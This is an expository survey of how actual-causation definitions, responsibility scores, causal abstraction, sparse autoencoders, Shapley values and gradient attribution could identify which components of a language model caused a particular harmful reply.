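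Knowing all of a network's equations isn't enough to identify what caused its output. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. Someone could record its every parameter and internal state and still have no straightforward answer to why it chose a particular move. The investigator also needs a rule for which counterfactuals matter, and the usual rule is to change one component at a time.

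Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this rule overlooks real causes in predictable ways. Mueller doesn't propose responsibility scores as the remedy, so their use here is an inference from the argument.

### What one-at-a-time tests miss

One problem is overdetermination. Mueller imagines two neurons that each push a third neuron, B, close to its ceiling. To put numbers on this, let

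$$B = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = 10(A_1 + A_2) - 5.$$

With both neurons at 1, B is almost exactly 1. Setting either one to 0 lowers B only to 0.993, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.007. Someone who ablated them one at a time would see B change by less than 1% each time and might discard both, although together they account for nearly all of B's activation. Mueller expects this kind of redundancy to be common, partly because engineers can prune large parts of a model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance.

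Backup heads are a case of preemption. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, a task called indirect object identification. Some of its heads, the primary ones, copy the right name to the output, and the backups do so only when the primary heads are disabled. Mueller holds that simple ablation would find the primary heads and miss the backups. That seems to overstate what simple ablation can find, since a backup that compensates fully would hide the primary head as well. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that simple ablation can miss both kinds of head.

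Halpern and Pearl's definition would count the primary head as a cause, like Suzy, while a backup that did nothing on that run would score 0, like Billy. Mueller wants to recover the whole mechanism, including the backups, which is a broader aim than explaining one reply.

The other main problem Mueller raises is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, yet the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a path through a circuit, the graph interpretability researchers often draw of the components behind some behaviour, doesn't by itself show that the last component depends on the first. Halpern gives conditions that would justify that inference, for example that the middle event lies on every path between the other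 two and that the first event can force it to take any of its values. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many components jointly determine each activation and signals have many routes around it. The whole residual stream after a layer could serve as a bottleneck, but it is too coarse a unit to interpret easily.

This affects which components an investigator finds. An earlier study mapped how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The map contained a feature in the model's fourth layer that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The search also found features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect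 the test texts more than how the model counts.

The same approach could work with responsibility scores, because the outcome φ can be any true-or-false statement about the model. An investigator could score the causes of the harmful reply and then, if one activation turned out to be decisive, score the causes of that activation. But multiplying the two sets of scores would repeat the mistake about the hiker.

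### Why keep counterfactual tests

Despite these problems, Mueller considers counterfactual methods the most usable available. Regularity theories, which define a cause as something its effect regularly follows, have trouble separating causes from correlates. Other theories define causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as momentum between billiard balls, but it isn't clear what that quantity would be in a transformer. A theory that defines a cause as anything that shortens the description of its effect could pick out variables that describe an output without producing it. Many of these theories exist because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials, but that difficulty largely disappears in a network.

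Mueller also argues that a faster search doesn't justify missing a few causes. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so a method that overlooks redundant parts could consistently miss the same kinds of mechanism.

A more serious objection is that the bottle and hiker examples involve events that either happen or don't, whereas activations and logits vary continuously. If every component has a graded effect, perhaps no cause would be missed. Mueller replies that graded effects have the same problems. One neuron can strongly influence a second, which can strongly influence the output, while the first barely affects the output. Redundant neurons still have small individual effects, as the example with B shows. Researchers also tend to keep only components above a chosen cut-off, which turns graded effects back into a yes-or-no list. For a harmful reply, the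 investigator has already made the outcome binary by asking for the judge's verdict.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which Mueller co-authored, makes the first part of this reply more precise. It proves that the effect measured by noising a component equals the effect measured by denoising it plus an interaction term, which depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In the example with B, restoring one neuron when both are off raises B by about 0.987, while removing one when both are on lowers it by 0.007, so the interaction is about −0.98. The interaction is zero when the rest of the network responds linearly, and it tends to be small when the paired prompts are very similar. In the paper's experiments, the rankings of attention heads by the two measures had a correlation of 0.996 on a task whose paired prompts differ by a single word,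 but only 0.15 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium.

Mueller concedes that when several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so ablating any one of them has a visible effect. In 2024, nobody had yet shown that simultaneous overdetermination occurs in large language models. Oskin has since found stronger evidence for it. On half of the predictions where the search succeeded, the model had more than one set of components that could produce the answer alone.

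### Four units and one verdict

Mueller suggests intervening on combinations of components, and activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Contingencies, in which the investigator changes some other units before testing the candidate, are a systematic way to try such combinations.

Suppose four units determine a harm score,

$$s = 3A + 2B + 2C + D,$$

and the judge calls the reply harmful whenever s is at least 5. All four units are at 1, so s is 8. To remove a unit, the investigator sets it to 0. Removing A leaves a score of 5, removing B or C leaves 6, and removing D leaves 7. The reply is still harmful every time, so none of the units passes the but-for test. Yet each becomes decisive after one other unit has been removed:

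| Candidate | Other unit removed | Score with the candidate at 1 | Score with the candidate at 0 | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |
| B | A | 5 | 3 | 1/2 |
| C | A | 5 | 3 | 1/2 |
| D | A | 5 | 4 | 1/2 |

A also becomes decisive when C or D is removed, and B and C each become decisive when the other is removed. D becomes decisive only when A is removed, because if B or C is removed instead, the score without D is still 5. The remaining checks in AC2(b) pass automatically, since no unit affects another. Under the modified definition, the causes are the pairs AB, AC, AD and BC. Every unit belongs to at least one of these pairs, so the responsibility scores are the same if an event gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes it.

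This example is less favourable to responsibility scores than it first appears. An investigator who looked at s instead of the verdict would see s fall by 3, 2, 2 and 1 as each unit was removed. Ordinary ablation would find all four units and rank them, whereas the responsibility scores are tied. Shapley values would also distinguish A from D, and replacement values other than 0 could change the scores. The responsibility score adds a count of how many changes it would take to reverse the verdict, which the individual effects don't show unless the investigator also knows that the effects are additive.

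Neurons in real models can behave much like these four units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the correct answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, patching in activations from a simpler question about only the first step, such as one whose answer is Simba. Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 20 of those 28, no single neuron was enough, and the smallest successful set contained between two and eight. The individual effects were close to additive, although on average a group's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

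If the smallest successful set that includes a given neuron has four members, the neuron's responsibility is 1/4, provided that it passes the rest of AC2(b) and that only these 12 neurons count as variables. Yavuz doesn't mention the Chockler-Halpern measure or calculate any scores, but the experiment collects most of the data needed for them.

### Commands, images and loan applications

Researchers have already used responsibility scores in AI systems, mostly outside the network itself. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply them to teams of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that send one another commands. After an accident, their system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for a smallest set of commands, X\*, whose removal would have prevented the accident while another set, W\*, stays frozen as it was. Each such cause receives the grade

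$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X^*| + |W^*|},$$

and an agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its commands. Two redundant commands score 1/2 each. The formula also answers a question that Halpern's modified definition leaves open, because it counts frozen variables in the denominator.

Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the incident without it and checks that the risk of the outcome falls. When language-model agents solved school mathematics problems together, Audita's errors in assigning responsibility were about a third as large as those of the standard baseline. In scenarios based on robot accidents, it exactly recovered the responsibility that Du and Chen had built in. This match is good evidence that the software applies its definition of responsibility correctly, but it can't show whether that definition is right.

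Exact replay is difficult because a server that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the results. Du and Chen therefore run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Someone tracing a harmful reply to components inside a model would need similar care, especially if the verdict were close to its threshold.

Du and Chen consider an attack in which a malicious agent adopts the policy of issuing a harmful command whenever an innocent agent sends a certain message. The innocent agent's message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with responsibility 1. Similarly, a head inside a network might copy a word from the prompt to a later position, where another component responds to it by producing harmful text. The copying head could score 1 even if it does the same thing on harmless prompts. Du and Chen deal with the problem among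 agents by asking which one breached a duty. Heads have no duties, so an investigator would need another test, perhaps a comparison with the head's behaviour on harmless prompts.

Other researchers have scored the inputs to a network. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) treats responsibility as an attribution score for a classifier's input features. An investigator can use this score without seeing the classifier's internals. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, ask which parts of a picture led a network to give it a label such as "dalmatian". They remove a region by painting it in the background colour. In the responsibility formula, k is the smallest number of other regions that must be painted over before painting over the region being scored changes the label.

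Computing exact scores for every pixel would take too long, so the program divides the picture into four regions, scores those, and subdivides the important ones. An unlucky division might split the dalmatian into four equally important quarters, so the program repeats this with several random divisions and averages the results. It then restores pixels in order of their scores until the network recognises the dalmatian again.

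Chockler and colleagues' definition is simpler than Halpern and Pearl's because painting one region of an image leaves the others unchanged. Attention heads within a single transformer layer are independent in the same way, since they work in parallel. The simplified definition could therefore apply to one layer at a time, with all later layers treated as part of the equation for the outcome, but it wouldn't work across layers. The shortcut of subdividing important regions might not work for the neurons in an MLP block. Chockler and colleagues attribute its success to the tendency of neighbouring pixels to belong together, and these neurons have no comparable arrangement.

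Many inputs do affect one another, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* covers this case. Its main example is a network that rates loan applicants, for whom high expenses without a high income lead to negative cash flow. The method finds every minimal set of facts that caused a rating under the modified definition, together with the smallest set of other facts to hold fixed. To save time, it groups contingencies and calculates the range of outputs the network could produce for each group. If every output in that range leaves the rating unchanged, the method discards the group. If every output changes the rating, the method has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again.

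The method handled models with up to 28 true-or-false variables within three minutes per case. A more general method in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) is practical for up to about 15. More than one minimal cause turned up in 68.7% of the test cases, so a tool that reported only one would often have missed others. In a case study of a US food-assistance programme, ignoring the links between facts more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

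Almost everything in a transformer affects something later, so the danger of spurious causes is at least as great as it is with facts about an applicant. But an investigator is better placed to avoid them in a transformer, because the weights give the exact links between activations. The links between facts about an applicant have to come from expert knowledge or data, and may be wrong.

### Neurons and attention heads

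Albantakis and colleagues designed their account of causation for systems that include artificial neural networks. They start from general principles taken from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. They are wary of definitions that researchers repair after each new counterexample, because there is little reason to trust such a definition beyond the cases already tested. They average over every possible state of the other units, weighting each equally, whereas Halpern and Pearl look for one contingency that reveals dependence.

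The averaging step distinguishes among the four units in the earlier example. If all 16 combinations of their values are equally likely, the reply is harmful in 7 of them. Fixing A at 1 raises the chance of a harmful reply from 7/16 to 3/4. Fixing B or C at 1 raises it to 5/8, and fixing D at 1 raises it only to 1/2. The full method then measures causal strength in terms of information, and can assign causes to groups of units as well as to single ones.

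The same researchers built an interactive demonstration, the Center for Sleep and Consciousness's *Actual Causation*, around a small network that classifies iris flowers. A user can select neurons in two layers and see how strongly one set caused the state of the other. To make the calculation possible, the program records each hidden activation as 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This discards much of what a neuron transmits, since activations of 0.01 and 10 both become 1. Even with this simplification, the full analysis works only for fairly small networks. The method also covers only direct links between consecutive steps, so an investigator tracing a harmful reply through dozens of layers would have to chain those links and would run into the problem of the hiker and the boulder.

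*A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page in Mechanistic Validity's May 2026 framework for testing claims about model internals, describes what a Halpern-Pearl tool for transformers would have to do. For each prompt, the tool would find the components that satisfy the definition, search for the contingencies that reveal them, and check that no smaller cause would do. It would then report how often each component was an actual cause. The page motivates this with a head whose average patching score over 100 prompts is 0.5. The head might contribute moderately on every prompt, or be decisive on half and irrelevant on the rest. Patching scores for individual prompts would already distinguish these cases. The stronger reason to build the tool is that it could find components whose effects other components mask.

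The page describes the program as a stub that is not yet implemented. To avoid an exhaustive search, it suggests ablating everything except the candidate, then restoring components until the output depends on the candidate. This method might find a contingency that isn't the smallest, so a responsibility score based on it could be too low.

Nobody appears to have published Chockler-Halpern scores for a transformer's components since then. The closest work is *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026), which patches sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B while freezing some later heads at their original values, so that these can't compensate for the patch. It takes the idea of freezing from actual causality, but it averages effects over many sets instead of finding the smallest contingency, and it measures the gap between two logits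 instead of a yes-or-no verdict on one reply. Freezing had mixed results. On GPT-2 and Llama, freezing every eligible head made the circuits they found worse by all three of their measures. On Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures.

Responsibility scores could be computed from Yavuz's tables with little further work, but only for the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected for each question, based on their measured and estimated effects in the otherwise intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look identical to a component that does nothing on this kind of evidence. A shortlist chosen this way may therefore leave out some of the units that contingencies are meant to reveal.

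## The case for scoring learned features and subspaces

An investigator who scores neurons or attention heads accepts the units that the architecture supplies. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that individual neurons are inadequate units of analysis, because one neuron often helps to represent several concepts. They compare a deep network to the weather or an economy, which researchers understand by grouping huge numbers of small variables into a few larger ones. On this view, Halpern and Pearl's definition could work well inside a network once the investigator has found suitable variables. Geiger and colleagues write about explanation in general, so applying their argument to responsibility scores is an inference.

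### Two neurons and their sum

Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, both have activation 1, and the reply is harmful whenever h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. If removing a neuron means setting it to 0, the reply stays harmful until both are removed. Each neuron therefore has responsibility 1/2, like the redundant parts in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit.

The investigator could describe the same state by the sum s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂. This loses no information, because h₁ is (s + d)/2 and h₂ is (s − d)/2. On this run s is 2 and d is 0. Setting s to 0 makes the reply harmless with no other change, so s has responsibility 1. d never affects the reply, so it has responsibility 0.

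The two descriptions count edits differently. Setting s to 0 while d stays at 0 changes both neurons, so one change in the new description is two in the old. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, merging ten voters into one variable similarly raised the remaining voter's score. A higher score is therefore not enough reason to treat the sum as a variable. If the neurons always rise and fall together and later layers depend only on their total, treating them as one variable seems reasonable. But if h₁ responds to requests in English and h₂ to requests that contain code, the score of 1/2 reflects a real redundancy that using the sum would hide.

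*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) offers another way to get a single cause. Its more abstract version of the Halpern-Pearl definition allows causes that contain "or", so an investigator could keep the two neurons as variables and ask whether "h₁ or h₂ was on" caused the reply.

### When a simpler model is faithful

Causal abstraction is a test of whether a simple model with meaningful variables describes a network correctly, although more than one simple model may pass. Let L be the network and H the simple model. An alignment gives each variable in H its own group of variables in L, with no overlap between groups, and may leave some of L's variables out. It also supplies two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the simple model, and ω does the same for interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

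$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big),$$

where Solve gives the values that all the variables take. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model. Both routes must end in the same state.

Most numbers that an investigator could write into a neuron have no counterpart in the simple model. Geiger and colleagues therefore rely on interchange interventions, in which the investigator patches activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), makes the matching swap in the simple model, and compares the results.

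*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition. The simple model has a variable that records whether to carry a one. The base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's changes the simple model's answer from 42 to 32. If swapping the corresponding part of the network also changes its answer to 32, that is evidence that the part holds the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the two models' outputs match.

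Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show an exact abstraction. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has one variable for each pair, which records whether the pair matches, and it compares the two variables. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each variable. The equation holds for all 531,441 choices.

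It is less clear whether actual causes also carry over from one model to another. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), an early paper in this field, mentions that its framework makes it possible to explore applying actual causation across models. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a case where a standard kind of abstraction turns a model that is right about interventions into one that is wrong about them. It would be safer to repeat in the network any intervention that a score depends on.

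### Finding the variables

A concept may be stored along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network checks whether two inputs are both 1, but its two hidden neurons store those inputs in coordinates rotated by 20°. When both inputs are 1, the neurons have values of 1.28 and 0.60. If an investigator changes the first neuron to 0.34, its value when the inputs are 0 and 1, the hidden state corresponds to inputs of 0.12 and 0.68, although real inputs are always 0 or 1. If the investigator first rotates the coordinates back by 20°, replacing the first coordinate with its value from the same 0 and 1 case changes the first input to 0 and leaves the second at 1.

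Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation from data:

1. The investigator chooses a variable in the simple model, a place in the network, and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy there.
2. The search starts with a random rotation of the activation vector at that place.
3. It runs the network on a base and a source, rotates both vectors, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back and finishes the base run.
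4. It makes the matching swap in the simple model to get the expected answer.
5. It adjusts the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to that answer, and repeats the process on many pairs.

As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, training changes only the alignment and leaves both models as they were. If P is the projection onto the learned subspace, the swap replaces the base vector h_b with

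$$P h_s + (I - P) h_b,$$

where h_s is the source vector and I is the identity matrix. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value.

Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a hypothesis about what the network computes. It is a small extra network whose encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the vector from the list. Training penalises both reconstruction error and large feature values. An investigator can then treat each feature as a variable, set it to zero and decode the result. This is attractive for studying harmful replies because the investigator doesn't have to write down an algorithm for producing them.

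The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, so Geiger and colleagues class these autoencoders as approximate translations. To compute a responsibility score, the investigator would have to decide whether to treat the part that the features miss as a variable. Joshi and colleagues point out that a feature's description, such as "requests for illegal access", may predict when the feature is active without confirming what it does.

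Scoring features instead of neurons may not remove redundancy. The features in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) had effects in the expected direction when ablated, but each contributed only a little to a distributed code. The paper suggests this is typical of large language models on tasks they can solve in redundant ways. If so, many features would fail the but-for test and have low responsibility, much as neurons do.

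### Contingencies made of subspaces

Suppose one subspace records that the user claims to be a security professional, another records that the request is framed as fiction, and either is enough for the model to comply. To score the first subspace, the investigator creates the contingency by replacing the second subspace's value with its value from a run without fictional framing. The investigator then replaces the first subspace's value with its value from a run where the user makes no professional claim, and checks that the model refuses. Next, the investigator restores the first subspace, leaves the second swapped, and checks that the model complies again. If these and the remaining AC2(b) checks succeed, and neither swap alone was enough to make the model refuse, each subspace has responsibility 1/2. These scores are easier to understand than a score for neuron 2,081 because it is known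 what each subspace records.

The definition in Geiger and colleagues already provides the necessary operation, since it lets each subspace take its value from a different source. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses swaps of this kind. A separate residual subspace holds whatever the aligned variables do not capture.

To set up contingencies, the investigator must also be able to change one variable without disturbing another. Geiger and colleagues express this as two rules. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. Subspaces at right angles obey both rules, but overlapping directions may not. If the two neurons are at (1, 1), removing everything along the first neuron's axis gives (0, 1), and then removing everything along the diagonal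 gives (−0.5, 0.5). The opposite order gives (0, 0). An investigator who used these two directions as variables would therefore have to specify the order of the edits.

Swapping a 16-dimensional subspace counts as one change if the subspace is one variable, but could count as 16 if each dimension is a variable. Chockler and Halpern's weights could account for the number of dimensions, but the investigator would need a reason to think that a concept spread over 16 dimensions is harder to change than one in a single dimension.

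### Scores from an imperfect abstraction

Learned alignments rarely satisfy the equation exactly. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow degrees of faithfulness, which depend on how the investigator compares states, assigns probabilities to interventions, and summarises the results. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs and averages the results. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops a stricter measure, the largest discrepancy over all the interventions, which reveals a bad failure even when the average is good.

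A responsibility score applies to one run, so an average accuracy is hard to use. If the accuracy is 90%, the swap that supports a particular score could be among the 10% that fail. A score may also depend on several swaps all working. If five swaps each had an independent 90% chance of matching the simple model, all five would match only 59% of the time. The accuracy also compares only outputs, so it doesn't establish that the intermediate values are right. This matters because AC2(b) requires the investigator to reset intermediate variables to their actual values.

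The investigator can avoid some of this uncertainty by finding a promising contingency in the simple model and then testing it in the network on the run in question. If a contingency with k changes passes every check in the network, the responsibility is at least 1/(k + 1). A score from an imperfect abstraction is therefore best reported as a lower bound, together with the abstraction's accuracy on similar prompts.

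### How well the methods find known variables

MIB tests whether a method can locate variables that researchers specified in advance, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the country of a named city, and the carried one in addition. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Single dimensions" are individual entries of the activation vector. A learned mask selects which of these entries, or which of the autoencoder's features, to swap. The random-subspace figures come from Muratore and Mathis (2026), *Programmable Semantic Interventions*.

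| Variable | DAS | Single dimensions | Autoencoder features | Whole vector | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 33 (33) |
| Answer position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) | 33 (33) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) | – |
| Carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 26 (26) |

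DAS has an advantage because it trains on the simple model's answers. The autoencoder comparison weakens the case for features more, because the same masking method did better with plain dimensions of the vector than with autoencoder features. That result may not hold for every unsupervised method of learning features. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry. Its features beat the unsupervised baselines on two of the benchmark's tasks and were often competitive with supervised methods.

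Nobody has clearly located the variable for the carried one in addition. DAS scored only 35% at its best layer in Gemma-2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. If a search for a "harmful request" variable failed, we likewise couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

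More flexible methods have raised some of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that adding a nonlinear step to DAS during training raised its average score for a city's country from 58% to 70% on Llama-3.1. The only such method tested on the carried digit did not improve the score. They also warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables the network doesn't contain, because the method itself learns to compute them.

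A strong effect can mislead even when the method is linear. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that swapping a subspace learned by DAS often changes the output more than swapping the entire vector. On CausalGym, another benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times that of the whole-vector swap. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. The usual training objective favours such parts because it rewards larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input.

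Scoring only a subspace could give a misleading picture of responsibility. Suppose a reply has a harm score of 8 and counts as harmful at 5 or above. Swapping a learned subspace lowers the score by 4, which makes the reply harmless. Swapping the rest of the vector raises the score by 2, so swapping the whole vector gives 6, which is still harmful. The subspace has responsibility 1 because the definition lets the rest of the vector stay as it was. But an investigator who reported only that score would omit that swapping in the complete source state at the same place wouldn't have prevented the harm. Running the whole-vector swap as well would show this.

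Muratore and Mathis reduce what the investigator has to assume. The investigator lists the answers that a variable can produce and states which one each swap should yield, without having to write a complete algorithm. The training targets come from the network's own probabilities. With equal data and training, the method performs about as well as DAS on the multiple-choice task but worse on facts about cities.

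Muratore and Mathis included questions that the model gets wrong, which MIB excludes. They swapped subspaces between science questions to see whether the model would answer the second question with its answer to the first. When the first answer was wrong, this happened on 85.9% of pairs if the subspace had been trained on the model's own probabilities, and on 72.1% if it had been trained on the correct answers. Subspaces trained on correct answers may therefore be a poorer guide to what a model did when it got something wrong. This is especially relevant to harmful outputs, which are often cases where a model departs from what its developers intended.

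Muratore and Mathis also found signs of redundancy in a subspace that held answer positions. When the question that received the swap used digits instead of letters to label its options, the model followed the new position less than half the time, though it answered such questions correctly 95% of the time. They infer that the model doesn't rely on the subspace alone for these prompts. So even a well-located variable can fail the but-for test and need a contingency.

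Their method works best when the possible answers form a short, explicit list, and they acknowledge that abstract variables may not have one. Harmful replies can take too many forms to list, so an investigator might have to ask only whether the reply begins with "Sure" or "Sorry".

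## The case for averaging over many interventions

In the earlier four-unit example, A and D both have responsibility 1/2, although A adds three points to the harm score and D adds only one. Chockler and Halpern's formula uses only the smallest contingency that works, so it doesn't reflect how many others would work or how far each unit moves the score. A third view is that the investigator should test a component under many interventions and report its average influence.

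Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate the complaint with two fires at a petrol station. One person drops a lit match beside a fuel pump. Another drops a match two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to a passing squirrel's tail, and the panicked squirrel runs to the station. In both cases some contingency makes the match a cause, so a definition that requires only that such a contingency exist treats them alike. Intuitively, the second person is less responsible. Urbaniak and colleagues also mention that Salimi and colleagues, who study databases, switched to a graded measure of causal effect after finding that Chockler-Halpern scores ranked the causes of query results in unintuitive ways.

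### Shapley values

The Shapley value was designed to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network, suppose that every component starts at its replacement value and the investigator restores the components one at a time, in random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

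Here N is the set of all n components, and v(S) is the outcome when the components in S are active and the rest have their replacement values. The fraction is the probability that the components in S, and no others, come before i.

For the four units, let v be 1 if the reply has at least five points, the minimum for the judge to find it harmful, and 0 otherwise. The units can be ordered in 24 ways. A changes the verdict to harmful whenever the units before it supply two, three or four points. D does so only if B and C come before it and A comes after.

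| Unit | Points | Orders in which it tips the verdict | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/2 |

Unlike responsibility scores, the Shapley values add up to 1, so they can serve as shares of the outcome. In the 11–0 election, the eleven voters are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11, compared with a responsibility of 1/6. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) later used Shapley values to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members.

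Averaging doesn't make the scores robust if the outcome is still a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose B contributed 1.9 points instead of 2. Removing A would then leave 4.9 points, just under the threshold, so A's responsibility would double to 1. A's Shapley value would also rise, from 5/12 to 7/12, and B's would fall from 1/4 to 1/12. If the outcome were the harm score itself, the Shapley values would equal the points, and B's would fall only from 2 to 1.9. An investigator who wants robust scores therefore needs a graded outcome as well as an average.

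Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of components, which is 16 runs for four units but about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore usually sample at random from the orders in which components can be added. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did this in *Neuron Shapley* for the filters of image classifiers. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Their algorithm concentrated its samples on filters that might still rank near the top. Removing just the 30 highest-scoring filters destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a widely used classifier. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) scored attention heads in multilingual language models and improved performance in a target language by removing heads that interfered with it.

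Both papers measured performance over many inputs. The same method could score components for one harmful reply if v were the verdict on that reply, but the investigator would need a new set of runs for every reply.

### Gradients and learned rankings

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes, and one backward pass through a network computes it for all activations at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses gradients to estimate what patching would do. If a is an activation and m is the output score, the estimated effect of copying a from the clean run into the corrupted run is

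$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide this estimate for every activation, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate forward pass for each. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda calculates that scoring every head at every position would be about 30,000 times faster.

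The gradient estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Nanda found that it worked reasonably well for small activations, such as the outputs of single heads, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. It also fails when an activation is close to its maximum. In the example based on Mueller's paper, either of two neurons can push neuron B almost to 1. When both are active, the gradient predicts that removing one would lower B by 0.000003. Removing one actually lowers B by 0.007, and removing both lowers it by 0.993. A gradient taken on the actual run can therefore underestimate redundant causes even more than ablating them one at a time does.

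Nanda recommends using the gradient estimates to draw up a shortlist of components, which the investigator then checks by patching. But patching can correct only the errors on the shortlist, so if the estimates miss an important component, the investigator won't test it.

Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient at several points on a straight path between two runs. If both of B's inputs move together from 0 to 1, each receives a score of about 0.497, which is half the total change and equals its Shapley value. The two methods can disagree when the inputs play different roles. Gradient methods need a graded outcome because the gradient of a yes-or-no outcome is zero almost everywhere.

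Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, raise a more general objection. They cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that any method whose scores are linear and add up to the total effect can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to local changes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have these properties.

Arora and colleagues instead train a ranking of components directly on the task. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method picks a random number k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then runs the network on a base prompt, blending each component's normal output with its output on a source prompt, so that a weight of 1 keeps the normal output and a weight of 0 replaces it completely. The method then adjusts the scores so that the network better preserves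 its behaviour on the base prompt. Because k keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for small and large sets of components, with each set nested inside the next. After a single step of simple training, the scores would on average match a version of integrated gradients.

The method came first on the circuit-finding part of the MIB benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps a top-ranked fraction of the network, patches everything else, and measures how much of the network's preference for the original answer remains. It repeats this for fractions from 0.1% to 100%, and the score is the area under the resulting curve.

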